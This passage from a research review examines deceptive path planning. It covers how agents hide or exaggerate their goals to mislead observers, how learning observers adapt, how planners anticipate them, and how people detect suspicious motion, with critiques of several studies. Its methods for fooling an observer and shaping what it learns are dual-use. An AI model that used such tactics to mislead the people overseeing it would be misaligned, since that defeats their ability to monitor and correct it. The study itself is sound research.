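The penalty is 0 when the observer is certain of a decoy, 1 when the true goal and the most likely decoy are equally probable, and 2 when the observer is certain of the true goal. For ambiguity, the penalty is the sum of the differences between the probabilities the observer assigns to each pair of goals.

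Because belief depends only on position, the charge does too. The planner can therefore use linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns $x(s,a)$ are the expected numbers of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the program minimises

$$\sum_{s,a} \gamma_a^{\,T_{\min}(s)} f(s)\, x(s,a)$$

The agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, counting the start as one entry, and must reach its true goal with the highest possible probability. Dividing $x(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in $s$ gives the policy. $T_{\min}(s)$ is the smallest number of steps from the start to $s$, so lowering the discount $\gamma_a$ reduces the penalty for distant states and encourages longer detours. If some states have no penalty, the agent could circle through them without increasing its total penalty. A second linear program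 therefore finds the policy with the fewest steps among those that minimize this total.

Unlike the gradient methods of Dragan and colleagues, this approach finds the best policy over the whole map for the assumed observer. Planning would be much harder if the observer remembered the agent's route, because the penalty for a state would then depend on how the agent got there. The planner would have to treat each remembered history as a separate state.

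### Short detours, long detours and none

Savas and colleagues studied the effect of $\alpha$ on a small map with two goals, where each step has a cost of 10. With $\alpha$ at 1 or below, the exaggerating agent only has to avoid the cells that a perfectly efficient agent might cross on its way to the true goal. At 5 and 6, it goes closer to the decoy because the observer tolerates small deviations. At 20 and above, it takes a shortest route to its true goal. The observer can then infer almost nothing from the agent's movement, so every state has a cost of about 1 and the path with the fewest steps has the lowest total.

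These values of $\alpha$ are meaningful only relative to the cost of a step. An $\alpha$ of 20 on this map corresponds to 2 on the earlier grid, where a step costs 1. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) extends the same kind of observer to teams of agents. It proves that the observer's prediction stays finite, even without a discount, if each step costs at least $\alpha$ times the natural logarithm of the number of available actions. With four actions and a step cost of 10, this condition holds up to $\alpha = 7.2$. Well above that, the observer may expect the agents to wander endlessly, and the goal has little influence on the moves the observer predicts.

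The earlier grid shows how an error in $\alpha$ hurts the agent. The agent is going to A but wants the observer to give B a probability of at least 0.88 while it climbs to the top row. The planner picks the shortest route that achieves this under its observer model, or the shortest route overall if none does. This target is fixed, whereas Savas and colleagues gradually trade off the observer's belief against the number of steps. The numbers here use the cheapest-route shortcut.

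| Assumed $\alpha$ | Route | Steps | Belief in B if the real $\alpha$ is 1 | Belief in B if the real $\alpha$ is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right 1, up 5, left 6 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 4 | Right 4, up 5, left 9 | 18 | above 0.999 | 0.88 |
| Above 5 | Up 5, left 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A planner deceives less well when it assumes the observer expects an efficiency of 1 and the real value is 4. The observer's belief in B stops at 0.62, and the agent would have needed six more steps to reach the target.

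A planner that assumes 4 when the real value is 1 thoroughly deceives the observer, but the agent walks 18 steps when 12 would have been enough.

A larger overestimate of $\alpha$ again prevents deception. The log-odds for B can't rise above $10/\alpha$ on this grid, so no route reaches the target when the assumed $\alpha$ is above 5. A planner that assumes 5 sends the agent on a 20-step route through B, while one that assumes 5.1 sends it straight to A in ten steps. If the real value is 1, the first planner wastes eight steps, and the second misses a deception that would have taken only two extra steps.

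An experiment that compared people's beliefs with the planner's predictions would reveal only the underestimate. With the 18-step route, people would be at least as deceived as the planner predicted, and when the planner gives up, its prediction is exactly right.

Programs that learn what a person wants from imperfect choices face a similar problem. In simulations for *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), overestimating the person's rationality, which is like assuming too small an $\alpha$, did more harm than underestimating it. A program that assumes very noisy choices draws cautious conclusions, which is fairly safe. Assuming too large an $\alpha$ is not safe in the same way for a deceptive planner, because with a large enough $\alpha$ it stops trying to deceive.

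A time limit caps the extra length of a deceptive route. In a simulated drive through Manhattan with real travel-time data, Savas and colleagues required the car to arrive on time with probability at least 0.8. With 40 minutes, the car first crossed the island as if heading for the decoy, but with 30 it took a shortest route, even though $\alpha$ was 1 in both cases. A direct route therefore doesn't show that deception was impossible under the planner's model.

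### What the user studies compared

Savas and colleagues tested exaggerated routes on people in two online studies. The first used a nine-by-nine grid with obstacles and two goals. It compared their planner's route with three others: a shortest route, a route from Dragan and colleagues' gradient method, and a route from Masters and Sardina that visits the decoy first. Each route was cut off at 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of its length, and they recruited 320 people, 20 for each combination of route and stopping point. Each person guessed the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

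The linear-programming route produced ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest route and twice as many as the gradient path. The route via the decoy also deceived significantly more people than those two (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The linear-programming and decoy routes misled people up to the halfway point, while the gradient path revealed the goal after the first quarter. Savas and colleagues report F(2, 228) = 27.344 for the overall difference between routes, but those degrees of freedom fit 240 people and three routes, not the study's 320 people and four routes.

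The second study, with 240 people, used four goals and left out the separate shortest-route condition. People also named the goal they thought second most likely. The linear-programming route was more deceptive than the route via the decoy on every measure (p < 0.001). It did not differ significantly from the gradient path in wrong first guesses or in confidence, but it led people to leave the true goal out of their top two guesses more often (p < 0.001).

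I would not read much into the win over Masters and Sardina in that second study.

 

Their rule picks the decoy closest to the true goal. On this map that decoy lay on a shortest route, so the agent made no detour. In both studies, Savas and colleagues also left out the route that avoids truthful cells, which had given Masters and Sardina the most deception relative to its length.

The studies rank routes but don't test the observer model. Savas and colleagues give $\alpha$ for the shortest route (20, with a step cost of 1) but not for the deceptive route, and they don't compare the predicted beliefs with people's answers. They also didn't show people routes planned for different values of $\alpha$. The gradient method assumes much the same observer, so its weaker result in the first study may be due more to the optimiser than to the observer model. The route via the decoy also worked well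 in that study, although it uses no predicted beliefs. The comparisons ignore route length, so they can't reveal wasted steps.

Testing the observer model means comparing its beliefs with people's. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) ran a Boltzmann observer on the same scenes people had judged, at nine temperatures from 0.0625 to 16. A temperature of 1 gave the best overall correlation with people's average judgments. A similar fit for the deception studies would have shown whether the planner's $\alpha$ was close to the viewers'.

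It might also have shown that $\alpha$ was not the main problem. In a study with 320 participants, Chen and colleagues found that people were biased towards goals near the starting point. The standard observer with equal priors has no such bias, because it measures progress relative to each goal's distance from the start. Changing $\alpha$ can't introduce this bias before the agent has moved, so the planner would need different priors.

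*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) tests its deceptive policies on three simulated observers, each using a different algorithm to infer rewards from behaviour. The policies misled the observers while keeping at least 98% of the reward available without deception. Using three algorithms is a broader check than using one, but all three start from the same averages of the observed behaviour, so they may share weaknesses that people don't have.

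### When belief leads to action

*Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) makes the agent's reward depend on the observer's beliefs. In its example, robbers earn 10 for every step they spend at their target bank while the police suspect another one, and lose 10 for every step when the police suspect the right one. The police suspect one bank at a time. After each move by the robbers, the police keep suspecting the same bank with probability $1-p$, and otherwise switch to one of the banks the robbers just moved closer to, if there is one.

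Robbers who go straight to the bank and stay there end up losing nearly 10 per step. Under the best policy, the robbers stay until the police catch on, leave, feint towards another bank and return, earning about 3.9 on average.

Ornik and Topcu then tested how being wrong about $p$ affects the planner's reward. They planned for $p = 0.1$, changed the real value, and measured the regret, which is the difference between the reward the planner got and that of the best policy for the real value. Errors of up to 0.1 made little difference, but larger ones could reduce the reward considerably. Since $p$ can't be negative, every error larger than 0.1 involved police who changed their minds faster than the planner expected. The tolerance for small errors makes sense because the same cycle of staying, leaving and returning works for a range of values.

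The police in that example have no choices to make. In the March 2025 planner by Suttle and colleagues, the observer picks an intervention, such as placing an obstacle at one of several points. Let $J_i(G)$ be the cost of reaching $G$ after intervention $i$, and $b(G)$ the observer's belief in $G$. The observer chooses

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \sum_G b(G)\, J_i(G)$$

The planner can then minimise either the expected cost that the observer believes it can impose, $\sum_G b(G) J_{i^*}(G)$, or the cost the agent will really face, $J_{i^*}(G^*)$. The first choice leads to something like ambiguity, and the second to something like exaggeration. A linear program again produces the policy.

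A change in the observer's belief now matters only if it changes the intervention. Suppose the observer in the earlier grid example can block either the way to A, which adds 40 steps to a journey there, or the way to B, which adds 10. It will block the way to A if it thinks the probability that the agent is going there is above 0.2. An agent going to A must bring that probability below 0.2 before the observer acts to avoid the block, and gains nothing by lowering it further.

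If the observer acts during the climb, one step to the right is enough when $\alpha = 1$, since it lowers belief in A to 0.12. When $\alpha = 4$, the agent needs three steps to the right, which lower belief to 0.18. A planner that assumes 4 when the real value is 1 wastes four steps. A planner that assumes 1 when the real value is 4 leaves belief at 0.38, and the observer blocks A. The agent then takes 52 steps when it could have taken 16, a regret of 36.

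With equally harmful blocks, the observer would simply block the more probable goal, which on this grid doesn't depend on $\alpha$.

The first objective is especially sensitive to errors. In this example, the cost the observer expects to impose is lowest when belief in A is exactly 0.2, where both blocks look equally good. The planner therefore steers the belief towards that value, where a small mistake about $\alpha$ can change what the observer does.

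On two simulated maps, Suttle and colleagues compared their planner with that of Savas and colleagues and with a conservative planner that prepares for the worst intervention regardless of belief. The agent followed its deceptive policy until the observer intervened, then took the shortest remaining route. On the first map, the Savas planner mostly produced shortest routes, with no deception. On the second, it made detours towards goals that the observer could not obstruct.

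The new planner's advantage depended on when the observer intervened. On the first map, it beat the older planner when the observer intervened in the first five steps. On the second, where the important period was steps 19 to 30, it beat the older planner's exaggeration strategy throughout that period but its ambiguity strategy only until about step 26. At other times the results were mixed, and the older planner did better on the first map.

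The observer in these tests can act, but Suttle and colleagues acknowledge that it is still the "naïve observer" of earlier work. It calculates its beliefs with the same formula, using an $\alpha$ the agent knows, and doesn't suspect that the agent is trying to mislead it. The agent also knows every possible intervention and how the observer will choose among them. The observer rates each intervention by the cost of a journey from the start, even if the agent has already passed the place it would block. No people took part, and the simulated observer reasoned exactly as the planner assumed, so the tests can't show what happens when the observer model is wrong.

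Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, return to a passive observer who expects an optimal path. Their planner works only a few steps ahead and can change its settings on the way, which would help an agent that discovered it was wrong about the observer. But the agent could discover this only if the observer acted. On the grid, if the observer blocked the way to A, the agent could infer that the observer's belief in A was still above 0.2. Ornik and Topcu point out that their robbers could likewise infer the police's beliefs from the rewards the robbers collect, but their simulated robbers don't use this information.

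## Observers who learn from earlier encounters

The police in Ornik and Topcu's example do not learn from their mistakes, so they are just as likely to fall for the robbers' feint no matter how often the robbers repeat it. A real observer who meets the same agent repeatedly can learn how it behaves, and a route that hid the goal the first time may reveal it later.

### Six encounters with one robot

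Dragan and colleagues tested this in their 2015 paper. They recruited 60 people online, 20 for each of three strategies, and analysed the answers of 51. Each person watched videos of the disc-shaped robot heading for one of two goals in six scenes. Each video paused halfway so they could guess the goal and rate their confidence, then played to the end, which showed them whether they had been right.

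One robot always exaggerated its motion towards the wrong goal, and another always kept its goal ambiguous. The third sometimes exaggerated towards the wrong goal and sometimes moved legibly towards the true one.

The third strategy is included because a robot that always lies is as informative as one that never lies. A viewer who notices that the robot always points to the wrong goal can pick the other one. Dragan and colleagues treated each encounter as a game in which the robot chooses whether to be honest or to lie, and the viewer chooses whether to trust the motion or infer the opposite goal. The table gives the viewer's score, and the robot's score is the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum.

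| | Robot is honest | Robot lies |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer trusts | 1 | −1 |
| Viewer distrusts | −1 | 1 |

Let $\ell$ be the probability that the robot lies. A viewer who trusts it scores $(1-\ell) - \ell = 1 - 2\ell$ on average, and one who distrusts it scores $2\ell - 1$. A viewer who has learned $\ell$ will choose whichever is larger, and so scores

$$\max(1 - 2\ell,\; 2\ell - 1) = |1 - 2\ell|$$

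The robot's best choice is $\ell = 1/2$, which makes this as small as possible. The viewer is then right half the time, regardless of experience. In the study, the robot lied in the first encounter, when nobody expected it, and used $\ell = 1/2$ afterwards. It lied in encounters 1, 2, 4 and 6 and was honest in 3 and 5.

In the first encounter, exaggeration fooled everybody, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth, constant exaggeration had lost much of its effect, and ambiguity fooled significantly more people than exaggeration did (F(1, 39) = 7.74, p < 0.01). Over all six encounters, ambiguity fooled people about half the time and exaggeration somewhat less often, though the difference was not significant. The mixed strategy produced more wrong answers than ambiguity (p < 0.001) or exaggeration (p < 0.0001).

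### Why the mixture did so well

The game explains only part of this. An even mix guarantees the robot a success rate of one half after the first encounter, the same rate ambiguity achieves. The mixed strategy did better because people kept trusting the robot. Even in the later encounters, they tended to be wrong when it lied and right when it was honest.

A simple model shows how honest encounters could maintain that trust. A viewer counts honest and deceptive encounters, starting with two honest ones already credited to the robot. The viewer trusts the robot when the honest count is higher, distrusts it when the deceptive count is higher, and guesses when they are equal. The table shows the probability that this viewer gives a wrong answer.

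| Encounter | Always exaggerates | Always ambiguous | Mixed sequence from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (lie) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (lie) |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 (honest) |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 (lie) |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 (honest) |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 (lie) |
| Expected wrong answers | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the three strategies rank in the same order as in the study. Each lie reduces the viewer's trust in the robot, and each honest encounter restores some of it. No other sequence of lies and honest motions would fool this viewer more often.

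That is a reason to be careful with the result. Against a robot that lied once and then tossed a fair coin each time, any viewer who fell for the first lie would be wrong 3.5 times out of six on average. People in the mixed group evidently all saw the same sequence, which contained four lies, so a viewer who trusted the robot throughout would have been wrong four times. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of the strategy from the luck of that particular sequence.

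From the second encounter on, that draw also alternates perfectly between lying and honesty. People may be good at spotting such a pattern. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), people played many rounds against programs that followed fixed rules. They exploited regular transitions from one move to the next, but had great trouble with more complex patterns. With a few more encounters, Dragan and colleagues' viewers might have worked out the alternation too.

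Dragan and colleagues expect that in a much longer series of encounters, people would end up trusting the robot about half the time, and the mixed strategy would then do no better than ambiguity. Six encounters are too few to test this, and each strategy had at most 20 viewers. The evidence that exaggeration deceives people less over time is also weaker than later summaries suggest. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues (2025) state as a general finding that overtly deviating towards another target deceives people only at first, but they cite only Dragan and colleagues' study for it.

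### Four hundred journeys past the same observer

A series of encounters can be much longer if the observer is a program. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, had an agent make 400 journeys across a grid with large obstacles and five candidate goals. They used grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells, and ran each experiment 100 times with different random seeds.

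On each journey, the observer sees the first 40% to 60% of the path, with the exact share drawn at random, and assigns a probability to each goal. After the agent arrives, the observer receives the whole path and the true goal, and the agent receives the observer's probabilities. Both can adjust before the next journey.

The observer is an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which processes the agent's coordinates one step at a time. It has no efficiency parameter, but Cao and colleagues trained it beforehand on shortest paths, so its initial predictions are based on efficient behaviour. After each journey, one training step raises the probability it assigns to the true goal for that path.

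One planner they tested, the ambiguity model, assumes a Boltzmann observer and looks for paths that fit several goals. It deceived the network fairly well at first, when the network had seen only efficient paths. But it took much the same route each time, so by the last journey the network had learned to recognise the goal early in the path.

An observer with enough records doesn't need the principle of rational action at all. It can replace the Boltzmann likelihood with a count of what the agent has done before:

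$$P(G \mid \zeta) \propto P(G)\, \frac{n_G(\zeta)}{n_G}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the beginning of the path, $n_G$ is the number of earlier journeys to $G$, and $n_G(\zeta)$ is the number of those that began with $\zeta$. A neural network matches beginnings less strictly, since it also generalises to those that resemble $\zeta$.

On the earlier grid, a planner that assumes $\alpha = 1$ misleads the standard observer by sending the agent one step right before climbing when the goal is A, and one step left when it is B. But an observer who has recorded a few journeys to each goal knows from that first step where the agent is going.

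If the agent instead climbs five steps first whatever its goal, the records don't help the observer until the agent turns. The fraction $n_G(\zeta)/n_G$ is 1 for both goals, so belief stays at the prior. An observer can't learn anything about the goal from a beginning that is equally common for every goal, and the even mix was one case of this. Sharing a beginning doesn't lengthen the paths on this grid, but it could require long detours when five goals lie in different directions.

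### Adaptation lag

To counter an observer that learns, Cao and colleagues built an agent that adjusts its policy after every journey to lower the probability the observer has just given to the true goal. This agent also became less deceptive over the 400 journeys. It adjusts to the observer it has just met, but that observer has learned from the same journey and has changed by the next one. Cao and colleagues call this delay "adaptation lag".

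In the two-goal game, if the observer starts out trusting the robot and expects it to do whatever it did last time, the robot chooses whatever would have fooled the observer in the previous encounter.

1. The robot lies, and the observer believes it.
2. The observer now expects a lie. The robot lies again, because that would have worked in the first encounter, and the observer names the right goal.
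3. The observer still expects a lie. The robot is honest, which would have worked in the second encounter, and fools the observer.
4. The observer now expects honesty. The robot is honest again, and the observer is right.

The robot wins every other encounter. If it anticipated what the observer was about to learn, it would alternate between deceiving the observer and being honest, and would win every time.

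Cao and colleagues' own planner, DeMP, is meant to anticipate the observer in this way. Like the reactive agent, it adjusts its policy after each journey, but it also groups journeys into blocks of two. At the end of each block, it measures how well the adjusted policy performs and uses the result to revise the policy the block started from. The next block starts from this revised policy. The aim is to find a starting policy that small adjustments can keep effective as the observer learns.

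For a block of one journey, the calculation looks like this. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting policy and $\theta_1$ the adjusted one, let $\phi_1$ be the observer after its learning step, and let $L$ be a loss that is high when the observer identifies the true goal. The effect of changing the starting policy is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta_0} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1}\frac{\partial \theta_1}{\partial \theta_0} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi_1}\frac{\partial \phi_1}{\partial \theta_0}$$

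The first term on the right side covers the agent's own adjustment, and the second covers the observer's. A different starting policy produces a different path, so the observer learns something different, which changes how easily the agent can deceive it next time. Cao and colleagues' proof that DeMP reduces the lag depends on this anticipation term.

DeMP kept the observer's belief in the true goal lower than any other method did throughout the 400 journeys, on both grid sizes, but its paths were slightly longer. The paper plots these results without stating the values. In a further test, pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever goal the observer thought most likely. Cao and colleagues ran 100 trials with agents and observers taken from the series after 50, 200 and 400 journeys. The pirates caught DeMP's agent least often, but they caught every agent more often as the observer gained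 experience.

### Anticipation or variety

It is less clear that DeMP works because it anticipates the observer. To calculate the anticipation term, the agent would have to know how the observer's network changes in response to a path, but it receives only the observer's probabilities. DeMP's update formula in the main text omits the term. According to an appendix, the program also used a first-order approximation, which drops second derivatives to save computing time. The anticipation term contains a second derivative, so the experiments seem to have been run without the term that the proof relies on.

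The variety of DeMP's paths could explain the results instead. They spread out over the map as the series went on, while the reactive agent's paths stayed close together. A network that learns from one path at a time will have trouble with an agent that keeps taking new ones, whether or not the agent has predicted what the network will learn. Cao and colleagues did not include an agent that picked among several deceptive routes at random, which would have been the natural comparison after the 2015 study.

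They varied the number of journeys per block. With one journey per block, DeMP performed about as badly as the reactive agent. Medium-length blocks gave the most stable deception, and very long ones did slightly worse because the starting policy changed too rarely. This shows that considering several journeys together matters in their set-up, but longer blocks could help by producing more varied paths as well as by improving anticipation.

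### What each side finds out

The set-up gives both sides generous feedback. Someone watching a convoy can realistically learn its true goal, because the convoy has to arrive somewhere. If the destination stayed secret, the observer would have no correct answers to learn from, and a fixed deceptive route might remain useful for much longer.

The agent's feedback is harder to justify. An enemy is unlikely to reveal its probabilities to the convoy after each trip. At best, the convoy might see where the enemy had laid its ambush, which shows the enemy's first choice but not how close the decision was. DeMP uses the full list of probabilities in its loss, and the paper doesn't test the method with less information.

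It is also unclear whether the goal the observer had to guess changed between journeys. According to the appendix, the true goal is drawn at random for every journey, but one pair of start and goal is also chosen at the beginning of each experiment. The policy takes only the agent's position as input, so it could not adapt to a new goal, which suggests that the goal stayed the same for all 400 journeys.

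If so, an observer could predict the goal very well without looking at the path. Suppose it counts visits to each of the five goals, starting each count at one. After $n$ journeys to the same goal, it gives that goal a probability of $(n+1)/(n+5)$, which is 0.73 after ten journeys and 0.99 after 400. The agent could not lower these probabilities by choosing a different route. The network did not learn this rule well enough to defeat DeMP, so part of DeMP's success may come from a weakness of this particular observer.

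Cao and colleagues' mathematical description allows other kinds of learner, including Bayesian ones, but they tested DeMP only with this network and learning step. The step uses only the latest journey, so the network may forget older routes, unlike an observer that stored all the paths. The proof also assumes that a small change in the path makes only a small change in what the observer learns, which would not hold for a person who suddenly decides that the robot is a liar. The conference version of the paper lists richer observer models as future work.

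### When the observer learns by another rule

A robot that plans for an observer's learning needs a model of how the observer learns, and this model can be wrong too. In the two-goal game, a robot that alternated between lying and honesty always fooled an observer who expected it to repeat itself. Another observer might expect the robot to alternate. The table shows how often each strategy fools each observer in the long run.

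| Robot's strategy | Observer expects a repeat | Observer expects alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Always lies | Never | Always |
| Does what would have worked last time | Half the time | Always |
| Alternates | Always | Never |
| Tosses a fair coin | Half the time | Half the time |

A robot that alternates because it expects the observer in the middle column will never fool the one on the right. Its regret is as large as possible, because always lying would have worked every time. A robot that flips a coin misses half the possible wins against either observer, however the observer learns.

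This game has the same payoffs as matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Researchers who study opponent shaping, which means acting to influence what another player learns, have used matching pennies to measure how much a player can gain by planning for an opponent that learns. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), the opponent is a simple learner that improves its policy a little after each of 100 episodes. Tossing a fair coin would earn 0 per round on average, and winning every round would earn 1.

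A method that looks ahead to the opponent's next learning step earned only 0.02, even with a perfect model of that step. A second method, which trains a good starting policy by accounting for all 100 of the opponent's updates, earned 0.01. Lu and colleagues' own method, which chooses a new policy for every episode while taking the whole series into account, earned 0.20, equivalent to winning about 60% of the rounds. Like the second method, DeMP trains a starting policy, but over blocks of only two journeys. The comparison is loose because route planning offers many more options than heads or tails, but it is another reason to doubt that anticipation accounts for DeMP's results.

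Much larger gains are possible with some opponents. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small language model against each other. One copy updated after every 20 rounds and the other only after 100, so the slower copy's training covered several of its opponent's updates. After training, the slower copy earned 0.99 per round, while two ordinary learners playing each other earned about 0. Giving one player a fuller record of the game without training it across several opponent updates did not produce the effect.

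Lu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that the opponent's learning rule is known. Their method works without this information, but it still learns by playing many simulated series against that opponent, which a convoy could not do with a real enemy. They tried several kinds of opponent, but trained the method afresh for each. Garcia Segura and colleagues varied how their opponents played at the start and also trained a new shaper for each one, but kept the opponents' learning rule the same. Neither paper reports how a shaper trained on one kind of learner performs against another.

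## Observers who suspect concealment

The people who stopped believing the exaggerating robot had already seen it lie, but an observer can also become suspicious on a first encounter, before the agent's goal is clear. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters and colleagues used a planner to produce suspicious behaviour and measured when people became suspicious. They wanted examples for training security staff and recognition programs, because few recordings capture the early stages of such behaviour.

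### Deceiving, obfuscating and loitering

The planner uses the standard observer but marks some candidate goals as risky, meaning the observer fears what will happen if the agent reaches them. It then builds three kinds of plan, all of which end at a risky goal.

An obfuscating plan keeps the risky goal about as probable as some other goal for as many steps as possible. On the earlier grid, if A is the risky goal and B is the safe one, an agent that climbs the middle column obfuscates at every step.

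A deceptive plan is supposed to keep some other goal at least as probable as the real one. Masters and colleagues generate such plans with a "shoe-tying" algorithm, named after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace while following a suspect. The agent repeatedly goes halfway to the risky goal and then walks purposefully to a random place. Once inside the radius where the risky goal must be the most probable, it goes straight there. The algorithm never checks the observer's beliefs, so its plans can fail to meet this definition. On the grid, an agent going to A could start with five steps to the left, which would raise belief in A above 0.999. The study therefore tests detours more than deception in the formal sense.

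A loitering agent does nothing to disguise its approach. It goes straight towards the risky goal until it reaches the same radius, moves randomly there for a fixed number of steps, and then finishes the journey.

### Four hundred and thirty trials

Masters and colleagues recruited 30 people online, showed each 15 videos and recorded 430 valid trials. The videos had three settings. In a warehouse, robots pushed boxes either into storage areas or out through a doorway, which counted as theft. In a hospital, robots drove either to charging points or to MRI scanners they were not supposed to touch. In a delivery network, trucks and planes carried three kinds of chemical, which were dangerous only if all three ended up in one place. Each person saw the three kinds of plan in every setting, along with a shortest plan to a risky goal and a shortest plan to a safe one.

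Viewers could press "Suspicious", which alerted security and unlocked a "Stop" button, or "Safe", which ended the video. The averages in the last three columns cover only trials in which viewers pressed the relevant buttons.

| Plan | "Suspicious" | "Stop" | "Safe" | Steps before "Suspicious" | Steps from nearest risky goal at that point | Steps from "Suspicious" to "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
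| Direct, safe goal | 23% | 12.6% | 52.9% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Direct, risky goal | 91.7% | 81% | 6% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Deceptive | 88.4% | 79.1% | 11.6% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Obfuscating | 84.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 81.6% | 9.2% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |

Concealment delayed suspicion but seldom prevented it. The deceptive agents took 14 more steps than the direct ones before viewers became suspicious, but those extra steps brought them only about three steps closer to the risky goal. Concealment also hardly helped agents reach that goal. Viewers failed to stop 19% of the agents that went directly to a risky goal, 21% of the deceptive ones and 26% of the obfuscating ones.

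Even the delay may mostly reflect the length of the plans. The paper gives the interval between "Suspicious" and "Stop" both in steps and as a share of the whole plan, which implies that deceptive plans had about 42 steps and direct plans to a risky goal about 21. On that rough estimate, people became suspicious roughly three quarters of the way through both. Masters and colleagues say that the type of plan still affected the timing after they allowed for length, but they later report F(4, 274.7) = 7.67 with p = 0.687 for what seems to be the same question. One of these two numbers must be wrong, because an F that large means a p far below 0.001. A p of 0.687 would mean that the type of plan made no detectable difference.

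Masters and colleagues call loitering the most suspicious behaviour because people waited longest between "Suspicious" and "Stop". But a wandering agent is not getting closer to the scanner, so people had less reason to hurry. Loiterers also start out exactly like direct agents, and people became suspicious of both at almost the same distance from the risky goal, so some of the suspicion probably came before the loitering.

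### Where the agent went or how it got there

According to the abstract, people found the generated plans significantly more suspicious than the baselines. For the share of "Suspicious" presses, that holds only against the direct plans to a safe goal. Against direct plans to a risky goal, all three generated plans scored slightly lower. (The paper reports that the type of plan still mattered with the safe plans left out. The four percentages differ by seven points at most, though, and with about 86 trials of each type, a simple test would not tell them apart.)

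The destination therefore had a very large effect, while the manner of getting there had little or none. The study did not include a concealing plan that ended at a safe goal, which would have isolated the effect of manner.

An observer that never thinks about concealment could produce much the same results. Suppose the standard observer on the grid, with $\alpha = 1$, raises the alarm as soon as its belief in the risky goal A exceeds 0.8.

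| Route | Alarm after step | Steps left to A |
|---|---|---|
| Left 5, up 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Up 5, left 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Right 1, up 5, left 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Any shortest route to B that never goes left of the start | Never | |

This observer catches every agent that goes to A and none that go to B. The last agent it catches is the one that feints to the right, and both concealing agents get closer than the direct one does. People in the study showed the same pattern, though less clearly. The data therefore don't show that anyone noticed an attempt to hide.

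The instructions also encouraged suspicion. In the warehouse and the hospital, people were told at the start that the robots knew they were being watched, and that somebody might have manipulated some of them into stealing or sabotage. Four of the five videos in each setting did show an agent heading for a risky goal. Because "Stop" only worked after "Suspicious", even a viewer who was certain of the danger had to press "Suspicious" first. A press could therefore mean that the viewer was unsure what the agent was doing, or that they were sure it was heading for the risky goal. Masters and colleagues invited people to explain their choices in writing, which could have distinguished the two, but the paper does not analyse the answers.

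Something besides the destination may have mattered. People were far more likely to distrust a direct plan to a safe goal in the delivery network than in the hospital (an odds ratio of 46) or the warehouse (6.5), although the agents in those videos were hiding nothing. The delivery network was harder to follow, and people in early tests had struggled to interpret what the agents were doing, so confusion alone may be enough to raise suspicion.

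### A belief about motive

Masters and colleagues borrow from social psychology the idea that suspicion is uncertainty about a person's motives. The standard observer divides its belief between goals A and B, so it cannot represent the suspicion that an agent is hiding something. The "neither goal" option doesn't help, because an agent that hides its goal still has one.

The missing variable is the reason for choosing the route. Call it $M$, and let it be either "open" or "concealing". Bayes' rule then gives

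$$P(G, M \mid \xi) \propto P(G)\, P(M \mid G)\, P(\xi \mid G, M)$$

The standard observer amounts to a special case that assumes every agent is open and so assigns zero probability to concealment. No behaviour can change that, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability that starts at zero.

On the grid, suppose that an open agent picks any of the 252 shortest routes to its goal with equal probability, and that a concealing agent always climbs the middle column first. The observer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is concealing its goal. Only one of the 252 routes to each goal begins with five steps up, so if the agent climbs all the way to the top row, belief in concealment rises to

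$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95/252} \approx 0.93$$

The observer's belief in A is still exactly 0.5, so it has learned nothing about which goal the agent has, but it is almost sure that the agent is hiding its goal. A planner that tracks only beliefs about goals would score this route as a complete success.

The route can also reveal the goal. An observer may think that agents with a risky goal, here A, have more to hide, and expect concealment from 9% of agents going to A but only 1% of those going to B. After five steps up the middle column, this observer's belief in A is 0.87, even though that route was meant to keep the two goals equally likely. The observer would reach the same belief about an innocent agent that happened to take the same route to B.

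*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) applies Bayes' rule to motives. It describes an observer that uses a person's choices to update its beliefs about their social preferences instead of a physical goal. Using such a model for a moving robot would require specifying how a robot with something to hide tends to move, and the "always climbs first" rule above is only a stand-in for that.

### Twelve people and two bottles

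People do not always conclude that a misleading robot meant to mislead them. In a 2015 paper, Dragan and colleagues tested this by having 12 people play a game against a robot. The robot reached for one of two bottles, and the player had to guess which one and grab it first, scoring more for a faster grab. In two practice rounds the robot reached predictably, once for each bottle. In the third round it reached deceptively, and the researchers then asked players whether it had seemed to be heading for the other bottle and, if so, whether that was intentional.

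Seven of the 12 players thought that the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, three gave a mechanical reason for the motion, such as "it went in that direction because it had to stretch its arm out", and two thought that a programmer had designed it by hand. Those two may still have believed that the programmer intended to deceive them, so as few as three players may have thought that nobody did.

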